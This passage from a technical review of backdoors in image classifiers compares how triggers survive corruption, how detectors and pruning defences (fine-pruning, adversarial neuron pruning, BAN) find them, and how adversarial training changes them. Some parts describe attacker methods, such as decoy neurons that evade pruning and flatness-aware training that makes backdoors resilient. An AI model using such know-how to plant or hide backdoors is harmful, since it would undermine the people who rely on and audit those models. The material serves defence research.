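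When Liu and colleagues ran TeCo on a benign PreActResNet-18 trained on traffic signs, using thresholds from backdoored models, it flagged about 55% of the clean pictures. The average false positive rate was 9% for backdoored versions of a different network trained on the same signs. The researchers suggest using this difference to detect backdoored models. It is also the closest result here to a direct comparison of benign and backdoored models on corrupted clean pictures, and it hints that poisoning makes a model's failures on them more uniform.

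The hint is weak because it comes from one benign model, and it doesn't show which model is more robust. The score would be equally low whether poisoning had made the model fragile or robust under every corruption. Reporting $A_{k,n}$ for several benign and backdoored models would settle this, and the researchers already had the images and code to do it.

### ASR under brightness, contrast and compression

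Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) report exact figures for a patch trigger in *Gradient Shaping*. They trained two ResNet-101 networks on CIFAR-10, one with an ordinary BadNets backdoor and one with a variant called GRASP. GRASP adds training pictures with a noisy trigger and the correct label, so that the model learns to respond only to a close match. It is meant to defeat defences that reconstruct the trigger by following gradients. The table gives the ASR after corruption.

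| Backdoor | Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Brightness | 91.2% | 88.7% | 85.6% | 81.0% | 74.6% |
| BadNets | Contrast | 70.0% | 55.2% | 16.8% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| BadNets | JPEG | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.2% | 44.3% | 39.2% |
| GRASP | Brightness | 90.0% | 88.2% | 84.9% | 78.7% | 69.2% |
| GRASP | Contrast | 76.6% | 59.4% | 33.2% | 16.9% | 13.6% |
| GRASP | JPEG | 69.4% | 64.1% | 60.1% | 50.9% | 42.5% |

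The BadNets rows show the unevenness that TeCo detects. At the highest severity, the trigger still works on three-quarters of the brightened images but on only 7% of those with reduced contrast, which is no more than expected if the trigger had no effect.

A plausible reason is that brightening raises all the colour values together, so the difference between the patch's dark and light pixels mostly survives. Reducing contrast pulls every value toward the average,

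$$x' = \bar{x} + c\,(x - \bar{x}), \qquad 0 < c < 1,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average value. With $c = 0.2$, a difference of 255 steps between black and white shrinks to 51.

Under reduced contrast, the ASR was 4 to 16 points higher for GRASP than for BadNets. This is surprising because a backdoor that requires a closer match to its trigger should be easier to disable by accident. Under brightness changes and JPEG compression, the two differed by less than seven points. Tolerance of noise on the trigger's pixels therefore doesn't seem to predict how well a backdoor works when the whole image is corrupted. But each row comes from one training run, so the contrast result could be chance.

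Corruption can also raise the ASR. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) studies backdoors that stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the model. In one VGG16 network, the ASR rose from 48.5% on uncorrupted images to as much as 99.8% under Gaussian noise. In a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, it rose from 32.7% to over 95% under several corruptions. The paper suggests that distribution shift may make backdoors more effective in some architectures.

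Corruption could raise the ASR in at least two ways. It may hide the object while leaving the trigger intact, so that the trigger has less evidence to outweigh. Or the model may assign most corrupted pictures to the target class whether or not they carry the trigger, which would raise the ASR even if the trigger had no effect. Counting how many corrupted pictures without the trigger are assigned to the target class would distinguish the two. Every ASR measured under corruption needs this control, especially when the ASR rises.

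### Triggers in the physical world

A physical trigger's position, size, angle and lighting vary from one photograph to the next. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks with a fixed digital trigger become far less effective when the trigger's location or appearance differs from what it was in training.

Attacks worked much better in the face-recognition experiments by Wenger and colleagues. Six of the seven trigger objects had an ASR of 94–100% in all three networks, except for white tape in DenseNet, at 81%. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who tested fixed triggers on variations that were missing from training. The poisoned training photographs used by Wenger and colleagues already showed the objects indoors and outdoors against different backgrounds, and were also flipped, shifted and rotated during training,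 so the networks learned a trigger that varied.

Earrings were the exception, with an ASR of 58–85%, mainly because of their position. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face and trained VGG16 networks on the result, the ASR was 99%, compared with 69% off the face. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered the ASR from 99% to 81%, and moving a bandana off the face lowered it from 98% to 72%. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, so they give less weight to an object at its edge.

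The attacker doesn't need photographs of people wearing the trigger object. Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto clean portraits and poisoned the training set with the edited portraits. Real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones.

Sunglasses and bandanas also kept a high ASR under blur, JPEG compression and noise, even at levels that noticeably lowered the network's accuracy on clean photographs. For some of the smaller objects, ASR fell along with clean accuracy. Large objects probably still work as triggers because they cover many pixels and have coarse shapes, which blur and compression mostly preserve.

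This could be a problem for TeCo, which Liu and colleagues evaluated on digital triggers. If a sunglasses trigger keeps working under nearly every corruption, the label rarely changes and the score stays low. If a smaller object fades at the same rate as the face, the picture would score much like a clean one.

Other detectors already perform poorly on physical triggers. STRIP caught only 11–41% of the triggered photographs in tests by Wenger and colleagues. Dao and colleagues tried four input detectors on one of their sunglasses backdoors. Three caught none of the triggered photographs, and the fourth caught 80% but also flagged 65% of the ordinary ones.

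## Sensitivity to adversarial changes in the weights

PGD and natural corruptions change the input image, but an experimenter can also adjust the model's weights slightly until it misclassifies clean images. In the experiments so far, backdoored convolutional networks begin to fail under smaller weight changes than benign ones, and many of their errors fall in the target class. The usual explanation involves backdoor neurons, which contribute to the trigger response but are mostly inactive on clean inputs.

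### Neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs

Gu et al. had found backdoor neurons in their traffic-sign networks. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) also found them in face-recognition and speech-recognition networks, and tested whether a defender could disable a backdoor by removing them. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and prunes the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs begins to drop.

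At first pruning had no effect, because the least active neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then it reached neurons that only the trigger activated, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply once 68–82% of the layer had been pruned, while clean accuracy stayed high. The defender stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by about four points. By then the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces with sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits with a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs with a sticky note.

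But a backdoor doesn't have to use inactive neurons. In the same paper, an attacker who expects pruning trains a clean network, prunes its inactive neurons and trains the backdoor into those that remain. The attacker then puts the pruned neurons back as decoys, with lower biases to keep them inactive. When the defender pruned a face-recognition network prepared this way, the ASR didn't fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg point out that a backdoor could also suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or depend on how strongly a neuron responds.

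Fine-tuning on clean data gives mixed evidence about how inactive these neurons are on clean inputs. It shouldn't change a neuron that is always inactive on them, and fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 92% on the traffic signs and 44% on the spoken digits. But it removed the face backdoor completely, which would be hard to explain if all the neurons involved were inactive on clean faces. Pruning followed by fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 29% on the traffic signs, 2% on the spoken digits and 0% on the faces.

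### Activating a backdoor neuron without the trigger

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for backdoor neurons by measuring how much damage a small change to each neuron can do. They scale a neuron's incoming weights $w_i$ by $1+\delta$ and its bias $b$ by $1+\xi$. If $u_i$ are the outputs of the previous layer, the neuron then produces

$$\sigma\Big((1+\xi)\,b + (1+\delta)\sum_i w_i u_i\Big).$$

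Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An adversarial neuron perturbation is the set of changes, one pair for each of the network's $n$ neurons, that raises the loss on clean images as much as possible within a budget $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi \,\in\, [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L_{\text{clean}}\big((1+\delta)\odot \mathbf{w},\,(1+\xi)\odot \mathbf{b}\big).$$

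PGD can solve this problem the same way it finds adversarial examples, except that it optimizes the multipliers instead of the pixels. The budget is relative, so $\epsilon = 0.2$ allows each weight and bias to grow or shrink by up to 20%.

Suppose a backdoor neuron raises the score for "bird". On a clean picture of a truck, its weighted input is 0.9 and its bias is −1.0. The sum is −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. If the perturbation raises the weights by 20% and shrinks the bias by 20%, the sum becomes 1.08 − 0.80 = 0.28. The neuron is now active and raises the truck's "bird" score without any trigger.

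The budget this takes depends on how far the neuron is below its threshold. For a positive weighted input $a$ and a bias of $-b$, the neuron becomes active when

$$\epsilon > \frac{b-a}{b+a}.$$

In the example, a change of about 5.3% is enough to activate the neuron. If the weighted input were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the change would have to be 82%. If the weighted input and the bias were both negative, no change below 100% to the neuron's own weights and bias could activate it, so the perturbation would have to change earlier layers.

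This mechanism should work best on backdoor neurons that are only just inactive on clean images. An attacker who lowers these neurons' biases, as Hong and colleagues do when they plant a backdoor by editing weights, might make them harder to activate this way. Wu and Wang didn't test models edited like this.

### Comparing backdoored and benign models

Wu and Wang compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: a benign one, one with a BadNets patch and one with an input-dependent trigger. Both backdoors targeted class 0 (airplane). Wu and Wang ran 300 PGD steps from a random start, each changing a multiplier by 0.001. At every budget, the two backdoored models misclassified more clean images than the benign one.

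Most of the backdoored models' errors fell in class 0. The benign model's errors also tended toward one class, class 3, so a concentration of errors in one class is not enough to identify a backdoor. But the backdoored models favoured their target class, and the favoured class's share of the predictions was much higher than in the benign model.

Poisoning also unbalances the classes, which might produce the same pattern. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. The BadNets attack relabels 5% of the images from the other nine classes as airplanes, so the airplane class grows to 7,250 images and the others shrink to 4,750 each. A model trained on more images labeled "airplane" might predict that class whenever something disturbs it.

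To check this, Wu and Wang trained another benign model on a dataset with the same class sizes, but with real airplanes in place of the mislabeled pictures. Its error rate under neuron perturbation was about the same as the original benign model's. It also classified far fewer images as airplanes than the BadNets model did.

A model with the clean-label SIG backdoor was also more sensitive than the benign models, and most of its errors were images misclassified as airplanes. This backdoor was planted by adding a striped trigger to 80% of the airplane pictures without changing any labels, so the classes stayed equal in size. The mislabeled images in dirty-label poisoning therefore can't be necessary for the effect.

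These controls make this evidence stronger than the counts of which classes adversarial images reach, because two of the three experiments behind those counts had no benign model for comparison. The main limitation is that all these backdoors had the same target class. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) partly addresses this with a BadNets backdoor aimed at class 8. When Chai and Chen used enough clean images to compute the perturbation, the errors favoured class 8.

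### Pruning the sensitive neurons

If the neurons that are most sensitive to these changes carry the backdoor, removing them should disable the trigger. Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights, and choose the masks by solving

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\left[\alpha L_{\text{clean}}(m \odot \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{b}) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L_{\text{clean}}\big((m+\delta)\odot \mathbf{w},\,(1+\xi)\odot \mathbf{b}\big)\right].$$

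The first term keeps the masked model accurate on clean images. The second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation in the budget, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In practice the method, adversarial neuron pruning, works as follows:

1. Set all the masks to 1.
2. Take a small batch of clean images, start from random changes to the neurons and move them one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss.
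3. Adjust the masks to lower the combined loss, and return to step 2 with a new batch. The main experiments used 2,000 rounds, a budget of 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.2$.
4. Set the incoming weights of every neuron with a mask below 0.2 to zero, and leave the other neurons unchanged.

In networks with batch normalization, Wu and Wang perturb the batch-normalization layer's learned scale and shift instead of the neuron's weights and bias, and apply the mask there too. The layer subtracts the mean of a neuron's values over a batch of images and divides by their spread, then multiplies the result by the scale and adds the shift. If the perturbation multiplied the neuron's weights and bias by 1.2, the mean and the spread would also grow by a factor of 1.2, so the normalized value wouldn't change.

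In tests on ResNet-18 with six attacks and 500 clean images, the method lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 96.44 percentage points, to about 1%, and clean accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-tuning on the same images with a high learning rate lowered the ASR by almost as much, 94.55 points, but lowered accuracy by 7.04 points. The earlier fine-pruning method lowered the ASR by 76.33 points and accuracy by 2.00.

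The effect of removing neurons is good evidence that the sensitive neurons and the backdoor neurons overlap. For the blended trigger, removing 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0.46%. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing just two neurons from the second convolutional layer cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43%.

But a strong perturbation also makes other neurons sensitive. Wu and Wang varied the budget and the number of gradient steps for the blended trigger:

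| Budget | Gradient steps | Neurons pruned | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% |

The last setting removed the most neurons and still left nearly a third of the attacks working. Wu and Wang think that such a strong perturbation makes so many neurons look suspicious that the method can't pick out the ones that carry the backdoor. Sensitivity is therefore a matter of degree. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR to find the best setting, so Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known attack such as BadNets, because the same settings worked for several triggers.

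### Other ways to measure sensitivity

Chai and Chen found two cases where neuron pruning fails. With only 10 clean images, the perturbed model's errors no longer favoured the target class, and pruning removed the backdoor much less reliably. In a small VGG network with six convolutional layers, the errors didn't favour the target class either, and no pruning threshold gave both a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy. Pruning at a batch-normalization layer removes a whole channel, which is the full output of one convolutional filter, and a small network has few channels to spare.

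Their alternative, adversarial weight masking, gives each individual weight its own mask. It also looks for the weakness in a different place. In its full form,

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^d}\; \alpha L(f(x;\, m\odot\theta), y) + \beta \max_{\|\Delta\|_1 \le \tau} L(f(x+\Delta;\, m\odot\theta), y) + \gamma\|m\|_1,$$

the adversarial change $\Delta$ is a single pattern added to every image, and $\tau$ limits its total size. The last term pushes the masks toward zero. The method doesn't perturb the weights at all. It finds a universal adversarial perturbation and then turns down the weights through which that pattern causes errors.

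Chai and Chen expect the pattern to be the planted trigger or something with a similar effect, which is often a reasonable guess for a backdoored model. But benign models also have universal perturbations, and the objective doesn't distinguish them from a trigger. The method may therefore remove a backdoor, reduce the model's ordinary adversarial vulnerability, or do some of each.

The next method needs no images. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. The constant $K_k$ of channel $k$ is the smallest number for which

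$$\|h_k(x) - h_k(x')\| \le K_k\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for any two images $x$ and $x'$. The paper computes an upper bound on this number from the weights alone and prunes the channels with high bounds. The reasoning is that a trigger usually changes the image only a little but has to change the model's answer, so some channels must respond steeply to it. The paper reports a strong correlation between a channel's bound and how much the trigger changes its activity.

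A high bound shows only that some change to an image could affect the channel strongly. That change might be a trigger or a feature the model needs. The bound also depends heavily on the size of the weights, which isn't always a reliable sign of a backdoor. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured how much removing each filter of backdoored ResNet-18 networks changed the loss on clean and triggered images. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that mattered equally for clean images. But two advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, can produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to tell from filters that do nothing useful.

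Removing some filters raised both the clean loss and the backdoor loss. Earlier pruning methods mostly assumed that each filter contributes to either the clean task or the backdoor. Removing a filter that contributes to both lowers clean accuracy, while keeping it preserves part of the backdoor.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, use Wu and Wang's perturbation mainly to decide whether a model has a backdoor. The perturbation alone was unreliable because results varied a good deal when they repeated the search on the same model, which they attribute to the random starting point. They therefore added a second mask, which keeps as few of the features entering the network's final layer as it can while still allowing correct answers. BAN then feeds the final layer only the features the mask left out, computed with the perturbed weights, and checks whether the predictions gather in one class.

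The second mask hardly affected the accuracy of perturbed benign models but sharply lowered that of backdoored ones. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional architectures and five triggers, BAN correctly classified 97.22% of the models, including all 60 benign ones. Neural Cleanse, an older detector that searches for an unusually small trigger for each class, correctly classified 60.56%.

| Method | What it changes or computes | What it measures | Clean data |
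|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Each neuron's weights and bias, by a relative amount | How far changing the neuron can raise the loss | 500 images in the main test |
| Adversarial weight masking | One pattern added to all images | How much each weight contributes to the errors it causes | Designed for very few images |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | An upper bound from the weights | How strongly a channel could respond to a change in the image | None |
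| BAN | Neurons' weights and biases, plus a mask on the final features | Whether the errors gather in one class | 1% of the training set's size, for detection |

Each of the four methods can expose a planted backdoor, but only neuron pruning and BAN test how the model responds to changed weights. Weight masking and the Lipschitz bound measure sensitivity to the input, so their success is weaker evidence that backdoors make the weights fragile.

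### How the trigger affects the result

BAN's detection rate was lowest for the blended trigger in VGG16, at 85%. The rates for the warping, input-dependent and colour-quantization triggers were 90–100% in all three architectures. Several earlier detectors that search a network's internal features tended to do worse than Neural Cleanse on the patch and blended triggers. To find out why, Xu and colleagues examined the final features of ResNet-18. They gave the final layer only the features that the mask had set aside and measured the loss on the correct labels. The loss was 0.26 for the BadNets patch and 0.20 for the blended image, but 2.34 for the WaNet warp and 2.80 for BPP colour quantization. The features set aside in the patch and blended models therefore still mostly indicated the correct class, so the mask had not isolated the backdoor well.

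This is consistent with the vision-transformer experiments, where adversarial examples could follow the internal shift caused by WaNet and BPP but mostly not the one caused by a patch. The cause may not be the same, because the architectures differ. The extra training that comes with WaNet, BPP and the input-dependent attack could account for some of the difference.

Fine-tuning separates the same two groups of triggers. Before repairing the models, Xu and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on clean data with a low learning rate. This left an ASR of 87.81% for the patch and 99.99% for the blended image, but less than 5% for the other three triggers. The patch and blended backdoors behave as if they used neurons that are inactive on clean images, while the other three probably rely more on neurons that clean images also activate. If so, describing a "backdoor neuron" as a mostly inactive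 neuron fits some planted triggers better than others.

Xu and colleagues' repair method, BAN, fine-tunes a model on two losses at once, one computed with its ordinary weights and one with adversarially perturbed weights. The perturbation activates the backdoor neurons on clean images, which gives fine-tuning a gradient to correct them. The average attack success rate fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. These attack success rates cover only the original triggers, and other inputs may still activate the backdoor in a repaired model.

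### Do backdoored models sit in sharper minima?

Training ends near a minimum of the loss, and a minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Researchers measure this with the Hessian $H = \nabla_\theta^2 L$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum, a small change $v$ to the weights raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^{T}Hv \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|v\|^2,$$

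where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. With $\lambda_{\max} = 10$, a change of length 0.1 raises the loss by at most 0.05. With $\lambda_{\max} = 176$ it can raise the loss by 0.88, enough to cut the probability of the correct class from nearly 100% to about 41%.

Sharper minima could help explain why backdoored models are more sensitive to neuron perturbations. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) conjectures that a backdoored model ends up in a sharper minimum because it has to fit both clean and poisoned data. It measured sharpness on clean data and found sharp minima for all six attacks tested. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) restates the conjecture as an observation and adds a theorem.

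The theorem assumes that the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $L_c$ on clean samples and at most $L_b$ on poisoned ones. It concludes that $L_c < L_b$ and that the backdoored model's overall loss is $L_b$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes no faster than $L_b$. The upper bound on the curvature of the loss is therefore higher for the backdoored model. A higher bound allows a sharper minimum but doesn't prove that training reaches one, so the claim still depends on the measurements.

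Other measurements are less clear. The *BackdoorBench* paper (2024) measured sharpness separately on clean and poisoned data. On clean data, the loss was usually flat around the backdoored models, except for the WaNet model, which had a $\lambda_{\max}$ of 176.2. On poisoned data, the loss around several models with a fixed trigger was even flatter than on clean data.

This is evidence against the idea that fitting a trigger generally requires a sharp minimum. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier papers, because a minimum can be fairly flat and still be sharper than a benign model's. The high value for WaNet could also come from its extra training.

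The 2023 paper also conjectured that moving a model to a smoother minimum removes its backdoor. In *BackdoorBench*, however, the loss on clean data became sharper after adversarial neuron pruning, a backdoor defence. Flatness therefore can't be necessary for removing a backdoor, at least by this measure. *BackdoorBench* concludes that more work is needed on how to measure sharpness accurately and how it relates to performance.

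The Hessian depends on how a network's weights express a function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes the Hessian but leaves every prediction the same. Wu and Wang's method avoids this problem because it changes parameters in proportion to their size. These changes can also be as large as 40%, whereas the Hessian describes only very small changes. So a backdoored model could be fragile under neuron perturbation without being in an unusually sharp minimum.

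*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) starts from the finding that fine-tuning on a little clean data can move a model to a nearby minimum without the backdoor. It proposes flatness-aware training to make backdoors harder to remove. An attacker who controls training could therefore weaken any link between backdoors and sharp minima.

### Architectures and attacks that weaken the signal

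Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and the method needs adjustment even among these. In Wu and Wang's tests, a budget of 0.4 worked for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 but was too large for MobileNet-V2, a network designed to be small. The optimization failed until they halved the budget. MobileNet-V2 also lost a lot of clean accuracy once they pruned more than 5% of its neurons, about the share they had to prune from ResNet-18 before its backdoor stopped working.

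In 2026 Karayalçin and colleagues noted that defences that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. One reason may be that a transformer's features don't necessarily line up with individual neurons. The backdoor direction the researchers found combines many activations, so there may be no small set of neurons to prune.

Channel Lipschitz methods are specific to convolutional networks. X. Wang and co-authors re-examined data-free defences of this kind in 2025, but Karayalçin and colleagues point out that neither that work nor the original method applies directly to transformers.

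Karayalçin and colleagues designed a different test for transformers that also needs no data. For each class $i$, they take the vector $c_i$ that the final layer uses to compute the class's score and count how many entries of $c_i^{T}W$ exceed a threshold in magnitude, where $W$ holds the output weights of the early layers. A high count for one class suggests a shortcut from the early layers straight to that class. The test easily found WaNet and BPP backdoors, but SSBA was often borderline, and it missed patch triggers such as TrojanNN. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could probably evade the test fairly easily.

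Changing the weights can also help the attacker. Some backdoors stay inactive, even when the trigger is present, until someone prunes the model. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives a lower limit on how much the weights must change before such a backdoor can work. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, the lead of the model's top score over the next one, and let $L_\theta$ limit how fast the scores change with the weights. The predicted class can't change as long as

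$$\gamma > \sqrt{2}\,L_\theta\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2.$$

The paper tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that pruning activates. For one triggered image, the bound ruled out activation as long as pruning removed no more than 10% of the weights. This guarantee covers only that image and depends on how accurate the estimate of $L_\theta$ is. Still, the experiment shows that a defender who tests the trigger only before pruning a suspect model could miss a backdoor that the pruning activates.

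*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) addresses conditional backdoors, which need a condition besides the trigger, and reports that traditional defences struggle against them. Its own method still prunes channels, but first uses clean samples to widen the gap between the scores of the backdoor class and the other classes, which makes the channels involved easier to find. The paper reports that this works against ordinary and conditional backdoors, in convolutional networks and vision transformers, with clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set.

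## What adversarial training does to a backdoor

BAN repairs a backdoored model by fine-tuning it to withstand adversarial changes to its weights. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand adversarial changes to its input images. Its effect on a backdoor depends largely on whether the training data includes poisoned images. Training a new model adversarially on data that includes them can make the backdoor stronger than ordinary training would. Fine-tuning an already backdoored model on adversarial examples made from clean images usually weakens the backdoor.

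### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They stamped a small pattern on the bottom-right corner of about half the pictures in the target class and left every label unchanged. Turner and colleagues had found this plain clean-label patch too weak to rely on. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 21 by 21 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training used five-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

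| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training also made much smaller attacks practical. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger had an ASR of 31.1% after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. With only a tenth of the target class poisoned, adversarial training raised the ASR from 15.2% to 88.9%. Adversarial training still raised the ASR when Weng and colleagues changed the number of PGD steps, used the single-step FGSM attack, limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each colour value, or doubled the number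 of filters in the network.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested whether a model also becomes more vulnerable to backdoors when it gains robustness without adversarial training. It added a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image, so that small changes to the image would raise the loss less.

| Strength of the penalty | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45.3% |
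| 0.005 | 0.7% | 80.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.035 | 13.2% | 99.3% |

Weng and her co-authors took this as further support for a trade-off, and both columns rise together. But most of the increase in ASR comes with the weakest penalty, when the model still fails on more than 99% of adversarial examples. Robust accuracy may be too coarse a measure here, since a model can become noticeably less sensitive and still fail at a given budget. It's also possible that the penalty changes what the model relies on well before it makes the model robust.

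Other results in the original paper show that ASR and robust accuracy don't always rise together. Weng and colleagues tested feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR from 64.1% to 99.6% while robust accuracy stayed at zero. On MNIST, denoising combined with adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 90.6% and an ASR of 20.8%, barely above the undefended network's 17.2%. The MNIST result is inconsistent with a strict trade-off, and the CIFAR-10 result shows that a model can become more vulnerable to backdoors without gaining adversarial robustness.

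### Why a robust model picks up the patch

Weng and her co-authors attribute the pattern to the features that robust models rely on. They plotted which pixels most affected each network's prediction, and the adversarially trained network relied more on large shapes that people also use. It can no longer rely on non-robust features, because PGD keeps altering them during training to cause errors. PGD doesn't remove the backdoor patch, so the patch becomes relatively more useful for prediction.

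PGD can reverse the signal from a faint texture with a budget that barely weakens the signal from a trigger patch. Suppose one detector in the network averages the shift of the patch's 27 colour values, and the trigger moves each of them by 128 steps out of 255. PGD with a budget of eight steps can lower the detector's output from 128 to 120, so about 94% of the evidence for "bird" remains. Suppose another detector responds to a faint feather texture that moves its pixels by two steps. PGD can push that output from 2 to −6, so the texture then counts against "bird". An ordinary network can recognize the stamped birds by their texture and has little need for the patch, but an adversarially trained network can no longer rely on the texture and can still use the patch.

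This also explains a trigger that Weng and her co-authors treat as something of an exception. Their "channel" trigger sets the blue values in a small region to zero. They call it non-robust because people hardly notice it, yet adversarial training raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Setting a blue value to zero usually moves it by far more than eight steps, so PGD can't undo this trigger either, which makes it a robust feature in the sense relevant to PGD.

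If this account is right, adversarial training should have less effect on dirty-label poisoning, because the model needs the trigger to fit the training data whether or not it can use faint textures. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers reported that dirty-label attacks succeeded about equally often after ordinary and adversarial training. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network already had an ASR of 100% with a dirty-label patch, so adversarial training could not have raised it in any case.

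The published NeurIPS meta-review (2020) objected to the framing for much the same reason. It called the phenomenon interesting but argued that the experiments showed, more specifically, that robust models rely on different features and are therefore more likely to pick up triggers placed on correctly labeled images. This describes the evidence better than a general conflict between two kinds of robustness does.

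A reviewer also asked whether, conversely, a successful backdoor lowers robustness to adversarial examples. The researchers replied that it possibly does, but that they saw very little difference in practice. This is useful because their networks were adversarially trained, whereas an ordinary network's robust accuracy is already zero at 8/255 and can't fall further. But the reply gives no figures for matched benign models, so a small loss is still possible.

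Adversarial training also affected defences against backdoors. The spectral-signature method removes training pictures whose activations are unusual for their class. Weng and her co-authors gave it the target class and the number of pictures to remove, but on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network it did only about as well as removing pictures at random. Of the pictures it removed, 50.1% were poisoned when half the class was poisoned, 10.6% when a tenth was, and 5.2% when a twentieth was.

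Neural Cleanse, which can also train a model to ignore the trigger it finds, worked better after adversarial training. With a complex watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after Neural Cleanse was 39.3% in the ordinary network and 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. But the ordinary network had dirty-label poisoning and the adversarially trained one had clean-label poisoning, so the training method may not be the only reason for the difference.

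### Matching the training to the trigger

If the patch becomes stronger because PGD can't remove it, training against changes that do disrupt the patch should weaken it. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this on ResNet-18 networks in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. Besides the usual adversarial examples, which make limited colour changes, they used spatial ones, which shift pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

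Spatial training left the patch with an ASR of 3.03%, at a clean accuracy of 84.21% on CIFAR-10. Gao's team suggest that shifting the pixels easily distorts the patch's checkerboard pattern. The same training lowered the ASR of a blended Hello Kitty picture only to about 80%. The usual PGD training worked much better on that trigger. With a budget of 4/255, it lowered the ASR from 98.47% to 4.56% and clean accuracy from 94.50% to 87.17%. Any of these kinds of training easily removed WaNet.

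Such training probably has two opposing effects on the model. The poisoned pictures teach it to respond to the trigger. PGD searches for changes to the clean pictures that cause errors, and if the model has begun to learn a trigger that PGD can imitate, some of those changes will resemble the trigger. The model then trains on trucks that have a trigger-like pattern but are still labelled "truck", which counteracts the poisoned pictures. This correction doesn't happen with a solid patch, because PGD can't reproduce the patch when it can change each colour value by at most eight steps.

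Random changes to the training images weaken a backdoor much less than optimized ones. Gao and co-workers compared models with about the same clean accuracy. The blended trigger's ASR was 56.86% after training with random noise and 4.56% after PGD training. The patch trigger's ASR was 44.98% after training with random spatial distortion and 3.03% with adversarial distortion. So the benefit doesn't come only from damaging the trigger in the poisoned images.

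The two groups' results differ at large PGD budgets. With a clean-label patch, Gao and colleagues found that the ASR rose with the budget and was still 100% at 12/255, but dropped to nearly zero at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70%. They concluded that the earlier finding was incomplete because it ignored the budget. But Weng and colleagues had also tested 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and their ASR was still 100%. The amount of poisoning may explain the difference. Weng's team poisoned 5% of the training set, or half the target class, while Gao's team poisoned 0.5%, or about a twentieth of the class. The architectures also differed, and neither group varied the budget and the poisoning rate together.

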